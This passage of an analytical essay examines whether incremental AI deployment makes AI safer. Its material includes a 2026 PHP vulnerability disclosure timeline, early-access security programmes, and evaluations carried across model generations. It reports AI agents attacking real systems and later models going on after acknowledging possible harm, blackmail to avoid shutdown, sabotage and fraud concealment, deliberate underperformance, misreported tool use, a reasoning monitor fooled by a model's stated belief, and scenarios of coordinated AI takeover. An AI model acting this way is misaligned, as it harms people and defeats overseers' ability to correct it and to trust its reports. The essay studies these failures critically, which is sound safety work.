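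Developers had found some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a researcher at the security company Wiz as saying that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". In early August, researchers at the company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI, turning an old, tolerated bug into an emergency. OpenAI and Wiz later found the same flaws independently.

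PHP's maintainers planned to publish a fix on October 22. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of what happened instead. Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026) quotes Amazon and Cloudflare on what they saw on their networks. Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
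| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers begin to spread online |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit at work |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several exploits circulating that day |
| October 21, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard releases repaired software early |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix, a day ahead of schedule |
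| October 21, 14:45 | Cloudflare has counted tens of thousands of further attempts |

The public fix came about 11 weeks after the flaws were discovered, longer than the head start that Project Glasswing gave its partners before Fable 5. Three teams found the flaws within about five weeks, so a capable attacker could probably have found them too. It is unclear how whoever was behind the October 17 attempt knew about them.

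Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. After the publishing software WordPress patched a serious flaw on July 17, Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) recorded a clear attempt to exploit it before midnight UTC, even though the researchers who reported the flaw had withheld the technical details to give defenders time.

The repair time r therefore includes both the time maintainers take to write a fix and the time users take to install it. Secrecy can protect users while the fix is being written, but once it is public, they need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The web host Webglobe updated supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, but the oldest versions took until the end of the next day, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. Many others were slower. Root.cz's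 *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites a count of more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations on October 23. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that about 73% of installations were running versions that the PHP project no longer supported.

The damage was nevertheless small. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that about three weeks after the fix, there had been millions of reported attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The number of attempts is misleading, because nearly all of the thousands of suspicious requests Webglobe saw came from tools that check whether a server is vulnerable. Cloudflare had also added protective rules about nine hours before the announcement, which shows that defenders can sometimes shield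 a system before they repair it.

Defenders were also lucky, because an attacker needed to know exactly which version and build of PHP a server was running. PHP's security team found that none of the exploits circulating right after the announcement worked. Better models could remove this kind of difficulty, so defenders may have less time to respond to the next flaw this serious.

### Who chooses the first users

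Early access gives power to those who get it. Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and they got both the best available tool and months of practice with it. Anthropic argues in defence that these companies maintain software that billions of people depend on, so their repairs protect everyone else. A fix to Firefox does protect other people, but it does much less for a hospital that wants to check its own network.

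OpenAI's programme is more open. Individual defenders can apply through ChatGPT, although the most permissive tier went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to TestingCatalog (2026). A larger first group can repair more, but it is also more likely to leak secrets. The PHP flaws leaked partly through a consultant who had heard about them third-hand and been told there was no embargo, according to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

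Restricted access also makes a developer's claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But Anthropic could let an independent auditor see the full records, which might have settled Garrity's question about why the ledger and the dashboard disagree. There was some outside access, since AISI got to test Mythos Preview.

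Governments may also choose the customers, as happened with GPT-5.6. TechCentral reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers". But a government has a legitimate role in this choice, because it can represent bystanders and may know about threats that a developer doesn't.

The problem with the shutdown of Fable 5 in June was the lack of rules. Stamos compared it with the grounding of an aircraft in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). When regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule applies and what it must do to fly again. Anthropic, he said, had no written standard to meet. A public standard would answer much of this objection while still letting the government stop a release. It would also make it harder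 for officials to favour one company over another.

### Open-weight models and the end of the head start

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are now some months behind the leading closed ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on the day of the June interview, and Stamos described it as only a couple of percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Nobody had yet published security evaluations of GLM 5.2. Opus 4.8 was well behind the Mythos models at hacking. On a benchmark of complete attacks that Epoch AI cites, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

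The lag sets an upper limit on c. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after 17 weeks, maintainers who need two weeks for a repair have 15 weeks to find flaws they can still fix in time, enough to complete the 12-week search. Maintainers who take the customary 90 days have about four weeks, and repair only a third of the flaws in time. If the lag shrinks to nine weeks, maintainers who take 90 days repair none of the flaws in time, and those who take two weeks repair 58%.

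A limit on skills, like the one on Astra, loses much of its value at the same moment, because nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model or recall it. Defenders get that model too, and by then they may have something better. If they have used their head start well, they will already have fixed most of the vulnerabilities that attackers can find with the open-weight model.

How long that protection lasts depends on whether software contains a limited number of serious flaws, which Stamos called an open question. The curl result suggests that repeated scanning can nearly exhaust what current models can find. In Firefox, however, Mythos Preview found ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier, though Mozilla may also have searched harder. If Firefox is more typical, defenders will need a new head start with every major model, and maintainers will receive the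 next set of reports before they have finished with the last.

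## Whether lessons from one stage hold at the next

At each step of incremental deployment, people learn something about the system they already have. What they learn helps with the next system only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. OpenAI held in 2025 that insights from earlier models are useful for later ones but not definitive, and much of the dispute over incremental deployment is about how useful they are.

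### The argument in five premises

The argument that small steps make AI safer depends on five premises:

1. Problems show themselves while the stakes are low.
2. People recognise them as problems.
3. A fix that works on one system also works on the next.
4. There is time to apply the fix before the next system arrives.
5. Systems that can help people manage the danger come before systems that could do irreversible harm.

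If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. This makes the argument look weaker than it is, because a partly true premise can still support it, as when a fix removes most of a fault.

The best-known critique is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if trial and error works, so researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. A commenter objected that trial and error can work to varying degrees, and that better methods might make it work well enough to keep people safe. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the faults their customers notice anyway, so researchers add little by working on those. This is a good reason to work on hidden faults, but it doesn't show that most dangerous faults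 will be hidden.

### Problems that stay out of sight

Wentworth mainly worries that trial and error can itself hide problems. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human feedback hides problems in much the same way, because it rewards whatever looks good to people, including faults they overlook. This can happen even with weak systems. One network learned to hold its hand in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball.

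Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes using many different checks, so that if one misses a fault, another is likely to catch it. The developer audits a model during training, for example with red teams and by examining its internal activity. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training, changes something and tries again. Monitoring continues after release. *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that each round of retraining favours models that pass the checks, whether or not they are safe. Charles Ofria's digital organisms came to pass his test through the same kind of selection.

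Running more checks makes it less likely that a model that passes them all still has a hidden fault. Suppose that one retraining attempt in ten removes a fault and the other nine only hide it, and that each check independently misses a hidden fault 30% of the time. With two checks, a hidden fault gets through 9% of the time, and about 45% of the models that pass still have it. With six checks, about 0.7% of the models that pass still have it.

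The checks are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that recognised every behavioural test could pass them all for that reason, though methods that examine its internal activity would be harder to fool. *Putting up Bumpers* predicts that its approach will work for systems of roughly human ability and become less effective once systems are much better than people at reasoning about safety.

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, answers Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. He imagines thousands of copies of an AI, each about as capable as a very bright person. Its developers are extremely careful and have trained it, imperfectly, to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and helps people find its faults. Harms expects such an AI to try hard to find its own schemes and mistakes, which would counteract the tendency to hide them.

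Wentworth objected in the comments that training can reward an AI for sounding as if it has examined itself, but not for actually doing so, and that faking is probably easier. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a student might cheat on one test, but passing each harder test under closer supervision is more evidence that the student understands the subject. Wentworth replied that people who rely on indirect signs like these are usually not measuring what they think they are.

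They disagree more about how certain anyone can be than about the likely outcome. Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility requires, which leaves about an 11% chance of success (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3). He describes the numbers as thinking out loud and argues only that failure isn't certain, which is a weak defence of trial and error for such a powerful system. His argument is less discouraging for current models, because people can still survive most of their failures.

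### Problems that nobody recognises

People can also see a system working and miss the danger in it. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the plans spread online. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI could have answered, but had no reason to bring it up. Testing more generators wouldn't reveal the problem, because they work perfectly as generators.

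A natural way to look for dangers is adversarial search, in which a red team asks what else people could do with the design. This works for dangers that someone on the team can imagine. Wider access brings in more people who might think of others, but by then the design may be public and impossible to withdraw.

The attacks by Claude models in 2026 show how people can recognise a problem and still underestimate it. Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness behind the attacks. For example, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. Yet Anthropic's audits before release did not indicate that anything as severe as the attacks was likely. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted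 solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Anthropic's first diagnosis after the attacks was also wrong. In July, it said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew this explanation. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later test on the record of the attack, one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning, accepted the model's stated belief that the setting was simulated and missed the attack.

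A developer who trusted the July explanation might have focused on making it clearer to models when they were dealing with real systems. Based on the later evidence, that would have helped only partly.

### Whether a fix survives the next model

Blackmail is the clearest case of a successful fix. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional firms, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of attempts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

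This large change has lasted through several generations. But Haiku 4.5's outputs also often stated that it was being tested, so its zero on a famous test is weaker evidence than a zero on a new test would be.

The blackmail seems to have happened because earlier safety training did not carry over to the next stage of deployment. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chatting, but it didn't prepare the models to work as agents with tools and a task of their own.

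Anthropic then compared several ways to correct the behaviour, using three tests that tempted the model to do things like blackmail or sabotage:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations much like the tests | 15% |
| The same situations, with the model also reasoning about its values | 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 3% |

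The advice data was the least like the tests and needed only about 3 million tokens, roughly 1/28 of what the other successful method used. Training on it also led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test can produce a good score without improving behaviour much in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models.

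*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for new scenarios and found that recent models from several companies sometimes sabotaged work or helped conceal fraud.

Anthropic also tested whether newer models would repeat the most worrying of the 2026 attacks. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training explain the improvement, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time. The 30% could therefore overstate how often they would take such actions against a real target, but it is still far too high to call the problem fixed.

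Other safeguards have weakened between generations. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. The prompts worked more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Claude 3.5. They worked less often on Mistral's newer Pixtral model, and the rate changed little for Alibaba's Qwen. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which may explain part of the increase, since a model that refuses nearly everything is hard to trick. Different groups of people rated the two generations, so small differences are weak evidence of change.

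The fixes that lasted seem to be those that a developer kept working on. A new model is not guaranteed to behave as well as its predecessor, since each model goes through its own training.

### Whether there is time to apply the lessons

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have decades to adapt. New AI methods may appear quickly, but people still have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

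Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Their example is Epic's sepsis-prediction tool, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about adopting new tools.

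They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours. Both improved by practising and learning from the results, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last. The ratio between the size of one round and the next also determines how much a clean record can prove about the next stage.

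The comparison works well for cars because the danger grows with the number of cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The attacks of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this view because they happened during training and testing. Hugging Face had not adopted the model that attacked it. Adopting AI slowly gives a hospital time to learn how to use it safely, but doesn't protect the hospital from someone else's model.

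Developers themselves adopt new models immediately and replace them quickly. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra eight weeks apart. If finding the cause of a fault and retraining takes 12 weeks, a fault that appears when one model is released won't be fixed until after the next model is out. The developer can delay the next model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but then the time to fix the fault comes from a decision to wait rather than from the pace of adoption.

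Safety practices also take time to develop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, points out that other industries took decades to reach mature risk management, and suggests that AI companies develop theirs the way they develop products, by publishing an early version, trying it, and revising it when something goes wrong. His main example is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place.

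Karnofsky concedes that early commitments will be vague and poorly justified, and wants critics to look at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

His case against waiting for a mature science is convincing, since the alternative in 2024 was mostly to have no commitments. But companies can also use revisions to make a commitment easier to keep. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training in February 2026, a few months before its models' attacks came to light. Critics can therefore learn little from the number of revisions unless they also check whether the requirements became stricter or weaker. Early release also works only if the first mistakes are small enough to learn from, so it can't be the only protection against a disaster that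 happens once.

### When danger comes before usefulness

If AI improves smoothly, some systems should fall between those that are harmless and those that could do irreversible damage. For example, a model would be bad at deceiving people before it was good at it, so a developer who regularly tested for this ability could see it growing and stop.

Whether a developer notices a dangerous capability in time depends on how often it tests the model. If a model goes from clumsy to skilful deception in two days of training, and the developer tests it once a week, there is only a two in seven chance that a test falls in those two days. Progress can be continuous and still too fast for anyone to notice in time. More frequent tests would solve this problem, provided that the developer is willing to stop training and the model isn't hiding the ability.

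Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that smooth progress would make the results gradual. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to 0.99 new ones on average, a single neutron produces a total of about 100 and the reaction dies out. Nothing special happens to the uranium between 0.99 and 1.01, but at 1.01 the reaction keeps growing, and after 1,000 rounds there are about 21,000 neutrons for each one at the start.

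Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened with human intelligence. Human brains gradually evolved to three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and are otherwise much like them, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. AI could cross such a threshold if, for example, it became good enough to build better AI, which then built even better AI. Because nobody knows where the thresholds are, we can't tell how close current models are to one.

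The comparison with brains is suggestive, but it is a single case, and evolution involved no testing along the way. Fission is a better argument, but it is also encouraging, because physicists worked out the multiplication factor and learned to control it. AI researchers don't have an equivalent number to watch, and finding one would be very useful. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that thresholds affect how urgently people should act, not whether superintelligent AI would be deadly.

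Smooth progress also does little good if AI becomes able to do irreversible harm before it can help people substantially with controlling dangerous AI. Systems developed between those two points would be dangerous without being much use, so slower progress would mostly prolong the danger unless people can find protection by other means. If the ability to help comes first, people can use the systems developed in between, and slower progress gives them longer to do so.

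The order probably differs from one danger to another. In cybersecurity, finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so U and D are close together, and the outcome depends on who gets access first and how fast repairs spread. In biology, D may well come first, because a model that helps somebody make a virus doesn't necessarily help a government produce and distribute a vaccine in time. For research on controlling AI, Astra's covert underperformance is a bad sign, because a model can be capable enough to help and still not do the work properly.

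### Having only one chance

Some people argue that learning from small steps must eventually fail because AI safety has a "first critical try". At some point, an AI might gain what researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take over from humanity if it tried. If it did try, people could not learn from the mistake.

Even with only one chance at that moment, developers can learn something beforehand. The Apollo programme landed people on the Moon at its first attempt, after years of tests and flights that went part of the way. Its engineers could rely on those rehearsals because the physics would be the same during the landing. With AI, it is difficult to know whether the rehearsals are similar enough to the real event. They would be misleading if an AI waited to misbehave until it could succeed, because the opportunity itself would change its behaviour.

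There may also be no single moment of this kind. AI could gain a decisive advantage in several ways, and people would have to prevent each differently:

- **One system could take over alone.** People can try to prevent this by making sure that no single system gets far ahead of everything that could oppose it.
- **A group of systems could take over by working together.** Keeping them from communicating unobserved would help, but this gets harder as people use AI to guard against other AI.
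- **Many systems could seize power separately at about the same time.** A war or a first successful attempt might prompt them all to act, even without a plan.
- **Many systems could gain power separately over a long period.** People would have more time to notice each case and reverse it, so small steps are most useful here.

Using copies of one model makes the middle two more likely, because the copies share the same faults. Suppose a takeover needed ten systems to join in, each with a 1% chance of doing so. If the systems were independent, the chance that all ten joined would be one in 100 billion billion. If they were copies that nearly always made the same choice, it would be close to 1%.

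The Hugging Face attack falls between these extremes, since most of the agents on the message board joined in but some refused. Adding more copies of a model that has already passed its tests can therefore be a large step.

### Forecasts made on one model and checked on the next

The best evidence that lessons carry over would be a forecast that somebody wrote down before seeing how the new system behaved and then compared with the result. The forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming that nothing will change.

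OpenAI has run a test close to this standard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, using the replay method that OpenAI later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

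The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13, little better than chance. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases with changes of this size.

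Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and for those the assumption of no change was usually closer. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

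Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation. But GPT-5.4 was an ordinary successor that did much the same work as the model before it, and they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do or access. The method is also poor at detecting rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

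Anthropic's published estimates of misalignment risk provide a looser test. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first as practice for future requirements. Karnofsky co-wrote it, and it is a good example of the early release he recommends.

| Date | Models | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
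| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models generally | Low |

NDTV reported the February estimate. In April, Anthropic added that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In June, the summary of the new models' system card at first gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate in August because of the cybersecurity incidents.

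The attacks don't prove the earlier estimates wrong, because the estimates concern much worse outcomes. An estimate like "very low" is also nearly impossible to check, whereas Williams and colleagues could be shown to be off by a factor of 21. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a stranger's machine in January, before Anthropic published its estimate for that model. Anthropic didn't discover the attack until August, so it made three successive estimates without knowing about it.
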